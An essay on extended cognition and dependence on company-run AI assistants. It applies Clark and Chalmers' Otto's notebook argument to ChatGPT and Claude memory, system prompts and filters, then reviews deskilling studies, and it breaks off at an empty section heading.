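# Extended cognition and dependence on AI systems controlled by companies

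## What is extended cognition, and what is different about a tool that a company runs?

Extended cognition is the view that a thinking process can consist partly of things outside the brain and body. When a person multiplies two long numbers on paper, the pencil marks are, on this view, as much a part of the calculation as the mental steps. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1990s, mostly using examples such as notebooks and slide rules.

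Many people now do part of their remembering, writing, planning and judging with AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. These are hosted AI systems, which run on the computers of the company that offers them (the vendor), while the user's phone or laptop does little more than provide access. A person depends on such a system if they would do clearly worse without it at things that matter to them. They then also depend on the vendor, which can alter the system or turn it off. The original argument for extended cognition makes it easier to discuss whether the system could be part of that person's mind, and what the vendor would owe them whether or not it is.

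### Tetris and Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, uses the computer game Tetris as one of its examples. Players have to fit falling shapes into a wall, often by turning them first. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, with 200 to select the button and 100 for the turn. Players often press the button before they know where the shape will go, because seeing it turned helps them judge whether it fits. This is called an epistemic action, which changes the world to make a thinking task easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because its purpose is the physical change itself.

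Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would grant that the implant's work is part of that player's thinking. But the implant and the button carry out the same kind of computation, and the obvious difference is that only the implant is inside the skull. Whether the skull matters is the point in dispute, so this difference can't settle the case. The rule behind this reasoning is now called the parity principle: if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts as cognitive outside it.

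Clark and Chalmers also defend a stronger view, called the extended mind, which holds that mental states such as beliefs can consist partly of things outside the brain. A reader could accept that cognitive processes extend beyond the brain and still hold that beliefs and desires are entirely inside it, so their best-known example is about a belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the fact was in her memory, ready for use. The entry in Otto's notebook was also ready for use, and it explains his walk in the same way.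 Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto had the belief before he opened the notebook, and that the entry was part of the belief.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument with Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and on their account he believes that the museum is there, so the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical. This seems to imply that anyone who can rewrite the notebook can change what Otto believes. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a notebook that someone has tampered with, but decline to give a verdict on it.

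Obviously not every scrap of paper is part of somebody's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case, which philosophers have come to call the trust-and-glue conditions:

- Otto uses the notebook regularly, and rarely acts without it when it bears on what he is doing.
- The information is easily available. He showers without the notebook, but Inga's beliefs also survive her being asleep.
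- He automatically believes what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past, and the entry is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are firm about the first three criteria but doubt whether the fourth, past endorsement, is necessary, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. This doubt hardly matters for Otto, who meets all four criteria, but it matters a great deal for a tool in which software writes the entries, because the user may never have endorsed them.

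### Extended, embedded, offloaded

The main rival view is embedded cognition, which holds that outside tools help thinking but are never part of it. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) gives the example of a man in a room whose only other living occupant is his best friend. He can find her by quickly looking for signs of life, without keeping a detailed mental picture of the room and searching it for a match. The room makes his problem much simpler, but all the thinking happens inside him.

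Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), describe the disagreement as one over whether Otto's notebook is a cause that acts on his mind from outside, as the embedded camp holds, or a constituent of his mind, as the extended camp holds. Both camps can agree on all the observable effects, including how much faster the Tetris player is with the button and how lost Otto would be without his notes. This makes the dispute hard to settle by experiment, so Rupert argues from economy instead. He says that if the two views explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the less radical one.

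Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for behaviour that a researcher can observe without deciding where the mind stops. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as the use of physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental effort. Tilting the head to look at a rotated picture is offloading, and so is setting a reminder on a phone. The term covers far more than the trust-and-glue conditions do. One glance at a borrowed street map is offloading, though nobody would call the map part of the borrower's mind. People could already offload some remembering to search engines and arithmetic to calculators, and *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can also offload reasoning and evaluation to generative AI.

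### The parts of a hosted AI system

Otto's notebook is a single object, but a user of ChatGPT or Claude deals with a set of parts, most of which the company can change separately.

| Part | Who can change it | Would the user notice? | Can the user keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor | If the model's name changes or the vendor announces it | No |
| Standing instructions | The vendor; users can add requests of lower rank | Rarely, from the answers alone | Only of what the vendor publishes |
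| Stored memory of the user | The vendor's software, and the user in part | Only where the vendor displays it | Of the displayed text |
| Filters | The vendor | If the vendor chooses to show a notice | No |
| Interface | The vendor; users can adjust some settings | New buttons, yes; new defaults, not always | Not a working one, since it needs the vendor's computers |
| Account | The vendor, and for some work accounts the employer | Yes, on losing access | No, though users can save their own text |

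The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns text into an answer, and users never get them. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company keeps all rights in the service, and users may not copy it or try to discover the underlying models.

A company can change how a model behaves without changing the model's name by rewriting its "system prompt", the standing instructions that precede everything the user types. In the Claude apps, this text supplies the current date and encourages certain habits, such as a particular way of formatting computer code. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company updates the text periodically and that the updates do not apply to the API, the connection through which programmers build the model into their own software. The same model can therefore run under different instructions depending on how the user reaches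 it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry dated 9 November that lists the newer Opus 5.5, which shows that the company had given the older model a new text while keeping its name.

The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these texts, compared the instructions for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The newer text had a long ban on reproducing lyrics and a request for briefer answers. It no longer had some rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting the user to keep talking, according to a summary that Willison had another AI model write. Few users would discover these changes from their own conversations. Even Willison could not see everything, because Anthropic leaves out some instructions, including the rules for ending a conversation. Users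 can write their own instructions, but these rank below the vendor's. OpenAI keeps a small set of rules that neither users nor outside developers can override.

Stored memory is the part that most resembles Otto's notebook. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, ChatGPT mainly saved notes in response to strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI has since moved to a background process that writes the memory from past chats without being asked. The latest version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), also revises stored notes, so a note about a coming trip becomes a note about a past one. The user can read and correct a summary of the memory. But the summary can leave things out, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original source. None of this is technically necessary.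 According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since August 2026 everything Claude remembers appears in a list where the user can edit or delete any item.

Filters are separate programs that check the traffic and can block or divert it. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models. Many flagged requests visibly go to a less capable model instead, and some get no answer. On its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic also checks stored memory, files and search results, so words the user never typed can trigger a switch. The vendor decides whether the user is told about the switch. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that one restriction in Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without telling users. It applied to requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but users could not tell whether a disappointing answer was one of those affected.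 After an outcry, the company apologised and, as Willison recorded, promised to make these switches visible every time.

The interface includes the default settings and the rules for how much of the earlier conversation goes back to the model with each new message. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to changes in the settings and software around the model. The API was unaffected. In early March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and had told users so. Later that month it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. In April a new standing instruction limited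 final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Users noticed that something was wrong but could not tell what. For a while Anthropic could not either, because it had trouble telling the reports from ordinary complaints and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problem.

The last part is the account, which the user needs in order to use any of the others. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend or close an account if the user breaks the rules, if it must do so to comply with the law, or if the person's use could cause harm. The user can appeal. OpenAI may also close a free account after a year of inactivity, with notice. If someone signed up with a work email address, their employer may take over the account and could then read its contents and lock them out.

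### Otto beside the user of a hosted system

Otto owns his notebook and writes every entry in it, so its contents automatically meet the fourth trust-and-glue condition, past endorsement. Nothing in the notebook changes while it is in his pocket, and a stranger would have to get hold of it to read it. OpenAI's terms let users keep the rights to what they type and give them the rights to the output, but users do not own the system that produces that output. Otto doesn't depend on such a system, because his notebook only stores information and he does the rest himself.

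Clowes and colleagues imagine Accessible Otto, who keeps his notes online instead of on paper. A company, hacker or government with access to them could follow his beliefs from a distance. Accessible Otto still writes his own notes, whereas ChatGPT with memory switched on writes notes for its user.

Unlike a stationer, the vendor can still change the tool, withdraw it and read what passes through it after the customer has started to rely on it. Changes are the hardest of these for users to follow. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of price rises and of changes to its terms that materially harm the user, but its terms contain no such promise about changes to how the model answers. If Clark and Chalmers are right that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person, their remark would apply first to these changes.

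Users can see when a company withdraws a tool, whether from one account or from everyone at once. OpenAI may discontinue its services altogether, with advance notice and a refund of anything prepaid and unused. In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 lost the model until Anthropic restored it with a new filter. A company can also read what users type, but this happens in the background of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* provide for automated systems and human reviewers to look for content that breaks the rules, and the company may also train its models on what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out.

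## Does an AI system run by a company become part of its user's mind?

The trust-and-glue conditions are about how a person uses a tool and don't include ownership. So the vendor's control over a hosted AI system doesn't immediately settle whether the system is part of its user's mind. A lot depends on what the user does with it. An imaginary caterer, Marta, keeps ChatGPT open all day with its memory switched on. She uses it to plan menus, draft quotes and answer questions about food safety. In March she told it to remember that a regular customer, Mr Linden, can't eat sesame.

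### Marta and the four conditions

Marta easily meets the condition of regular use. In *Memento's Revenge*, a reply to critics of the extended mind, Clark explains that Otto won't say he doesn't know something until he has looked in his notebook. Marta behaves the same way when asked about her customers. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably not count as part of anyone's mind, except perhaps for someone "unusually computer-reliant" who was also skilled with the technology and trusted it. Reliance like Marta's is less unusual now. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31% of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, though much of that use is surely more casual than hers.

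Access is hardly a problem either. Marta has to type a question and wait a few seconds, which is slower than remembering. But Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman called Lucy whose brain has only a slow link to her memory, and they say she still has the beliefs stored there as long as she can retrieve them without a struggle. Outages would matter only if they often came when Marta needed the information.

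It is less clear that an AI system meets the condition of automatic belief. On Clark's account, for a resource to count as part of someone's mind, they should usually accept what they retrieve from it without the scrutiny they would give another person's opinion, and trust it about as much as a clear memory. He ruled out Google on a phone for this reason. Marta believes the sesame note without a second thought, but when she asks how long cooked rice keeps, she checks the answer against official advice because a mistake could make her customers ill.

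She fails the condition of past endorsement more often than any other. She endorsed the sesame note, but ChatGPT also writes notes from her old chats in the background, and she may never have read the one about her preference for suppliers who deliver before eight. She couldn't have endorsed the answer about rice in the past, because ChatGPT didn't compose it until she asked.

### Stored notes and fresh answers

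"ChatGPT" is therefore too large a thing to test in one go. Marta's three kinds of material come out quite differently.

| | The note she asked for | A note the software inferred | A fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it exist before she asked? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does she believe it automatically? | Yes | Often, without noticing it | It depends on the subject |
| Has she endorsed it in the past? | Yes | Only if she read it and agreed | No |
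| What is it most like? | Otto's own entry | An entry in someone else's handwriting | Advice from a colleague |

The first row matters most for the extended mind. The argument about Otto concerns what he believes before he opens the notebook, so it works only if the entry is already there. The sesame note is already there too, so if Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, Marta believed all along that Mr Linden can't eat sesame, even in weeks when she never thought of him.

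In the rice example, there is no entry. One could reply that the model's weights contain the information, but then Marta would already believe everything the model would tell her on any subject where she would trust it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether someone believes the contents of the page in front of them before reading it. It would be even stranger to say that Marta already believes the model's answer, because the model hasn't written it yet. It seems much more natural to say that she acquires the belief when she reads the answer and accepts it, as she would if a colleague had told her.

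Answers that an AI system generates on the spot fit the idea of extended cognition better than that of extended belief, because extended cognition is a claim about processes and doesn't require a stored belief. Clark and Chalmers say that when a Scrabble player rearranges tiles to find a word, the rearranging is part of the player's thinking. Marta may spend twenty messages working on a menu with an AI system, rejecting a starter, moving a dish and asking what goes with fennel. This seems to be the same sort of activity, except that the AI system also makes suggestions, which Scrabble tiles can't do. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) puts such work in a separate category, "midtended" cognition, somewhere between a person's deliberate creation and the extension of a mind by a tool.

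Even the sesame note differs from Otto's notebook entry, because Otto reads the entry himself, while Marta usually reads a menu that the model wrote with the note among its inputs. The model may have given the note too little weight, or the memory summary may have left it out. Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, together with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, sees a convergence between the extended mind and systems that fetch stored text before they answer. The two do resemble each other, but in such a system the stored text reaches the user only through a newly written answer. Marta does what Otto does if she opens the memory list and reads the note herself, but if she just asks for a menu that Mr Linden can eat, she is relying on the model as well.

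### AI extenders

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) point out that the parity principle is hard to apply to a tool that does things no human brain could do. Some philosophers had already stopped requiring that the tool and the brain work similarly. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), these "second wave" theorists hold that a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, as long as the process arises from the interaction between the two and would be different without the tool.

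The computer scientist Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Vold take this view. They define a cognitive extender as an outside element, physical or virtual, that enables or improves a person's thinking when coupled to them, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. Sometimes its removal leaves the person worse off than before they used it, because their own ability has weakened in the meantime. An AI extender is one that uses AI. Unlike a notebook, it carries out cognitive processes itself, and it may also build a model of its user and adapt to them.

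Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to show how an extender differs from outsourcing and internalisation. Someone who gives a program a whole novel and takes back the result has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the program's output until they can reproduce its better solutions has internalised them, and no longer needs the program for those. The program is an extender when a person who knows a little of both languages works through the text with it, learns where it fails and corrects the sentences that make no sense. The result may be much better than either could manage alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write this as A[E], a person A extended by a tool E, to distinguish it from A + E, a collaboration between two parties. They regard the tool's lack of autonomy as crucial, because the person has to be the one doing the task.

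The definition is rather loose. A ladder's whole benefit also disappears with the ladder, so the definition depends almost entirely on the word "coupling", and Hernández-Orallo and Vold acknowledge that the limits of that term are unclear. Still, the distinction is useful for Marta. When she goes through a quote with ChatGPT line by line, she is a candidate for extension. When she asks for a complete menu and forwards it unread, she has outsourced it, even though she used the same app for both within the same hour.

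Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account also applies to AI agents, which work through tasks on their own. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, describes companies that turn an employee's messages, procedures and past decisions into an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on the employee's behalf. Zhao thinks such an agent can meet the criteria for becoming part of the employee's cognition, although present versions capture only a snapshot of the person. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, the employee is outsourcing work to the agent, however well it imitates them. If they are right, the more AI systems do by themselves, the less of their work belongs to the user's mind.

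### Can a system be part of the mind if its answers need checking?

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that seeing this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with AI, reports that Clark also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits which ensure that the thinking people delegate improves their own instead of degrading it. The paper applies this to researchers. Researchers who use AI to find a reference or convert a unit still do the judging themselves. They give up some of it when they have AI summarise papers they would otherwise have read, and most of it when they ask AI which questions matter and what to conclude.

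This advice is hard to reconcile with the trust-and-glue conditions. Hygiene requires people to look critically at what an AI system tells them, while Clark's earlier essay says that Otto must not feel compelled to check and double-check his notebook. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people who use a model well don't believe it automatically, so for them the model is "consulted, not extended". Their evidence includes a 2024 finding that language models expressed 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, so a user couldn't tell from the tone which answers to check. They also describe automatic acceptance as the main way in which teams of humans and AI go wrong. They prefer the concept of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic belief.

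The argument is good, but it applies only to users who check what the model tells them. The condition concerns what users actually believe, and the many users who believe whatever the model tells them meet it. Oddly, this makes a gullible user a better candidate for an extended mind than a careful one. That is less damaging than it sounds, because people also have many ordinary memories they should doubt. But it does mean that a tool can be part of someone's mind without deserving their trust.

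Trust also varies with the subject. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person may meet the conditions in one narrow area, and suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant could hold that person's beliefs about which dishes they like. Marta might decide, after a year without a mistake, to stop checking her customer notes but keep checking everything about food safety. That would be hygiene too, since she decides once what to trust instead of examining every answer. So the verdict of Margondai and colleagues seems right for open questions and mostly wrong for stored notes. It also depends on error rates, so if models made so few mistakes on some subject that a sensible person stopped checking, the objection would no longer apply to that subject.

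### Coupling, constitution and bloat

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole approach rests on a mistake, known as the coupling-constitution fallacy. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) summarizes the criticism by saying that a thing can be coupled to a cognitive system without being a constituent of it. The oxygen in Marta's kitchen is constantly available to her brain, and she would stop planning menus within minutes if it ran out, but nobody thinks the oxygen is part of the plan. On this view, the conditions measure how dependable a connection is but leave out what would make the connected thing cognitive.

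Adams and Aizawa suggest that one thing missing is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Thoughts have such meaning, they say, whereas written words mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean. Clark replies that someone who pictures two overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is obviously thinking, even though they are using a convention in their head. At most, he argues, conventional symbols have to be connected to thoughts that mean something by themselves, and Otto's entries are. Adams and Aizawa grant that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process has to be free of convention.

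Their other suggestion is to look for scientific regularities. Human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall for the last items on a list, but they put the chances of finding interesting regularities across notepads, photo albums and tattoos at "slim to none". Clark thinks that processes inside the brain may turn out to be just as varied, and that only research can tell. He is probably right that research is needed, but that leaves the case for extended cognition dependent on future findings, which would also have to cover assistants like ChatGPT, a further kind of thing unlike the others.

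Another reply tries to specify which kind of coupling is enough. Froese and colleagues built a very simple simulation of two agents that influence each other by sound. They argue that the fallacy rests on a misunderstanding of nonlinear interactions, whose joint effect isn't the sum of separate contributions. The philosopher Orestis Palermos defends a similar criterion, the feedback loop. On this view, when two things continuously shape each other, an observer can't divide the outcome into separate shares and has to treat them as a single system.

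This criterion also addresses cognitive bloat, the worry that if a notebook counts as part of the mind, the phone book, the library and the web will too. Clark admits that his view "bloats Mind too large" for many tastes, though his conditions exclude some candidates, such as a book on a shelf at home. A hosted model makes the worry worse because every customer uses the same weights, which would then be part of millions of minds. Clark wouldn't object to the sharing itself. He says that if scientists found a way for one person to tap into another's memories, those memories would still belong to the person they came from. But it is much harder to accept that each of a model's millions of users has its entire knowledge in their mind.

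Requiring a feedback loop excludes whatever the model could tell Marta about Roman law, since that plays no part in any exchange with her. The twenty messages about the menu qualify because each one depends on the last, but so do her phone calls with the fishmonger. Clark and Chalmers accept that one person can occasionally be part of another's mind, but anyone who wants to exclude the fishmonger needs a further condition, such as Hernández-Orallo and Vold's requirement that the extender lack autonomy. The sesame note does badly on the feedback criterion because it has not changed since March. Since the trust-and-glue conditions favour stored notes while the feedback criterion favours live exchanges, requiring both would leave very little of ChatGPT in Marta's mind.

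Zhao tries to turn the two-way requirement into something measurable. The system has to learn how this particular user decides, and do it better than a model of the average person would. The user has to have changed as well, so that losing the system hurts more than a switch to an equivalent tool. All this should last for at least six months. Zhao writes the requirement as

I(H_t ; A_t) > τ

where H_t is the state of the user's thinking at time t, A_t is the state of the AI system, and τ is a threshold. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about either by knowing the other. A spell-checker scores low, because nothing in it depends on how the writer's thinking develops. ChatGPT's weights don't change for Marta either, but its memory of her does. The software revises the notes after her chats, the notes affect later answers, and the answers affect what she asks next, which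 makes the memory as a whole part of a slow loop even if a single note never changes.

The system must also perform the mental function nearly as well as the person did before, including in situations it hasn't encountered. Zhao says that the two studies cited as evidence of adaptation don't measure all the conditions together. Even a perfect score wouldn't persuade Adams and Aizawa, because mutual information measures coupling. To get from coupling to the conclusion that the system is part of the person's mind, Zhao assumes functionalism, the theory that whatever plays the role of a mental process is one, and calls this assumption "non-negotiable".

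Rupert's remaining argument is that the embedded view is simpler. Clark and Chalmers say theirs is. One could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, looks it up, and then forms a belief about the museum. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and finds it needlessly complicated. Nobody says that Inga believes the address is in her memory, consults her memory, and then forms a belief. Otto uses his notebook just as unthinkingly, so the extra step explains nothing.

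For a hosted system, the extra step often does explain something. Marta believes that ChatGPT is unreliable about food safety, that it was down on Tuesday, and that it has been worse at seasonal menus since the last update. These beliefs about the tool itself are needed to explain why she checked one answer and not another. On quiet days, when she asks about Mr Linden and acts on the reply, the explanation doesn't need them, and the extended description is simpler. Rupert's view is therefore strongest when the tool is prone to change, and vendors change these tools often. His view is also compatible with much of what enthusiasts want. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be modelled as part of the self because it shapes attention and choices before people begin to deliberate. A designer could adopt that model without believing that it is literally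 true, and whether the moral conclusions need it to be true is a separate question.

### A part of the mind that someone else can edit

Clark and Chalmers didn't say whether Otto believes what an intruder writes in his notebook, but their conditions nearly settle the question. Otto still uses the notebook regularly, keeps it to hand, and believes the new entry as soon as he reads it. The entry fails only the condition of past endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers doubt is necessary, citing memory tampering as one reason. Anyone who drops that condition must accept that Otto believes the entry even before he reads it. Keeping the condition avoids this conclusion, but it also means that Marta doesn't believe the notes ChatGPT's software inferred about her until she has read and accepted them. Applying the condition to intruders but not to the vendor's software would require a further principle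 about who may write in the notebook.

By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, a vendor's power to change Marta's ChatGPT notes doesn't show that the notes aren't among her beliefs. They consider the objection that someone might take Otto's notebook away, and reply that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain. That possibility doesn't show that Inga has no beliefs now. The vendor's ability to read Marta's notes doesn't matter on Clark's view either, because he thinks private access is just a contingent feature of human memory.

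But users of hosted systems live with regular updates, while few people have a surgeon who makes adjustments every few weeks. If Inga did have such a surgeon, we would still say that she had beliefs and that somebody kept altering them. The belief itself would be in doubt only if the alterations came so fast that she could no longer count on finding the address. Frequent change can therefore disqualify a tool by making it unreliable, even if the user makes the changes. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding maintainability to the trust-and-glue conditions. This kind of condition could bear directly on hosted systems, where the vendor does nearly all the upkeep.

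The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that the parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, so signals between them need little checking, while notebooks and diaries exist in a shared space where others may gain by deceiving their owners. Clark answers that whether a notebook is part of its owner's mind depends on how far the owner actually guards against deception. If Otto doesn't worry about tricksters who copy his handwriting, perhaps the notebook is as secure as it needs to be. If someone interferes and Otto notices and grows wary, the notebook then stops being part of his mind.

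Clark's criterion depends on whether users trust a tool, not on whether its vendor deserves that trust. This has an unattractive result: the tool remains part of users' minds if the vendor changes it without their knowledge, but may cease to be if the vendor announces the change and they become cautious. When Anthropic quietly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, users who didn't know would have kept trusting it, so its status under Clark's criterion would not have changed for them.

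Rachael Brown, a philosopher, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, look at whose interests the tool serves. Their paper is titled "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" (ANU, *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*). In a ScienceAlert article, they define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with a host while the host bears a cost. Smartphones began as something closer to mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, like that between people and their gut bacteria. Then some of the most popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. In ANU's *Smartphones the parasite of the modern era*, Brown claims only that users and phones are like hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

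The surgeon reply doesn't answer this argument, because Brown and Brooks are talking about what phones do in everyday use, not what someone might do to them. Biology also supports their case. A tapeworm lives inside the body, in constant exchange with it, but isn't part of it. On the usual view, neither are helpful gut bacteria, so the point doesn't depend on harm. Downes (2025) says the journal paper describes smartphones as "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them, and that such partners can bring benefits as well as harms. ChatGPT could likewise be a very good partner for Marta without being part of her mind.

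A process can serve someone else's ends and still be part of a person's mind. An advertising jingle stuck in someone's head serves the advertiser, but it is still part of that person's thinking. The Brains Blog's *Extended Mind-Wandering or Mind Invasion?* is consistent with this. It accepts that some smartphone use is extended cognition, but asks whether "mind invasion" would be a better name for it. So a company's control over a tool doesn't prevent the tool from becoming part of its user's mind, though it gives users a reason to care which parts of the tool they let in.

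It is also unclear how far the parasite argument applies to AI assistants. Brown and Brooks based it on apps that compete for attention, whereas Marta may be paying a subscription for an assistant that saves her time. Brown herself says it is hard to know whether AI tools are "making us dumber" or freeing people to think about other things. The sesame note plainly serves Marta, but a closing question added only to keep her typing would serve the vendor.

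Brown and Brooks base a test for such relationships on cleaner fish, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish and sometimes cheat by biting them. The larger fish limit this cheating by noticing the bite and then chasing the cleaner away or not coming back. Marta could notice a bad note by reading her memory list, but if a new standing instruction made the menus favour one supplier's products, she would see only a plausible menu.

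## What happens to people's own abilities when they hand thinking to AI?

Using ChatGPT may change what Marta can do without it, whether or not it is part of her mind. She may become worse at planning menus on her own than she was before. Her trainee, who has planned every menu with ChatGPT, may never learn to plan one alone. Both may also believe they could manage without it when they couldn't.

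People often call all of these problems "deskilling", but each claim needs different evidence. To find out whether Marta has lost a skill, a researcher has to know how good she was before. To find out whether AI kept the trainee from learning one, the researcher needs a comparison with similar trainees who learned without AI. To find out whether either of them is mistaken about their ability, the researcher has to compare what they think they can do with what they can do. Few studies collect more than one of these kinds of evidence.

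### The Google effect and "cognitive debt"

In 2011, long before ChatGPT, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less of a piece of information if they expect to be able to look it up later, a finding known as the "Google effect". Parts of the effect failed to appear when other researchers repeated the experiments, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018, and Margondai and colleagues now cite the study only as history. The general trade-off is better established. Offloading information helps people with the task at hand, but they remember less of what they offloaded.

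The best-known study of ChatGPT and the brain needs similar caution. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest neural connectivity and the weakest sense that the essay was theirs. In the first session, 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt" and reported that it lingered in the last session, when ChatGPT users wrote unaided. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues think the results can be read more conservatively, and another published comment documents problems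 in the analysis and reporting.

Even if all the measurements hold up, they don't show that anyone became worse at writing. Someone who hands over most of a task has less to do, so their brain would probably be less active. They would also find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose.

### Skills that never form

The strongest evidence concerns people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with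 GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base students' grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm.

Students were randomly assigned to the tools, so the result is causal. The GPT Base students probably learned less, rather than losing an ability they already had, because they tried to use the model as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch" while the textbook group solved problems. The GPT Tutor results show that the harm depended on the tool's design. Its safeguards were a modest success, since students who used it did about as well as they would have with a textbook.

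Experienced adults can miss out on learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

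The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill. Programmers also need it to catch an AI system's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
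|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

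The groups are far too small to rank the patterns. Participants also chose how they worked, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions and also learned more for other reasons. Still, no group average fell between 39% and 65%. The two people who averaged 86% started much like those who averaged 39%, by having the assistant write the code. They then asked it questions to check their understanding of the code, and finished about four and a half minutes later than the 39% group.

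Data from ordinary studying support the same conclusion, though they can't establish the cause. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they did persistently worse on later questions that they answered under supervision.

### Doing worse once the tool is gone

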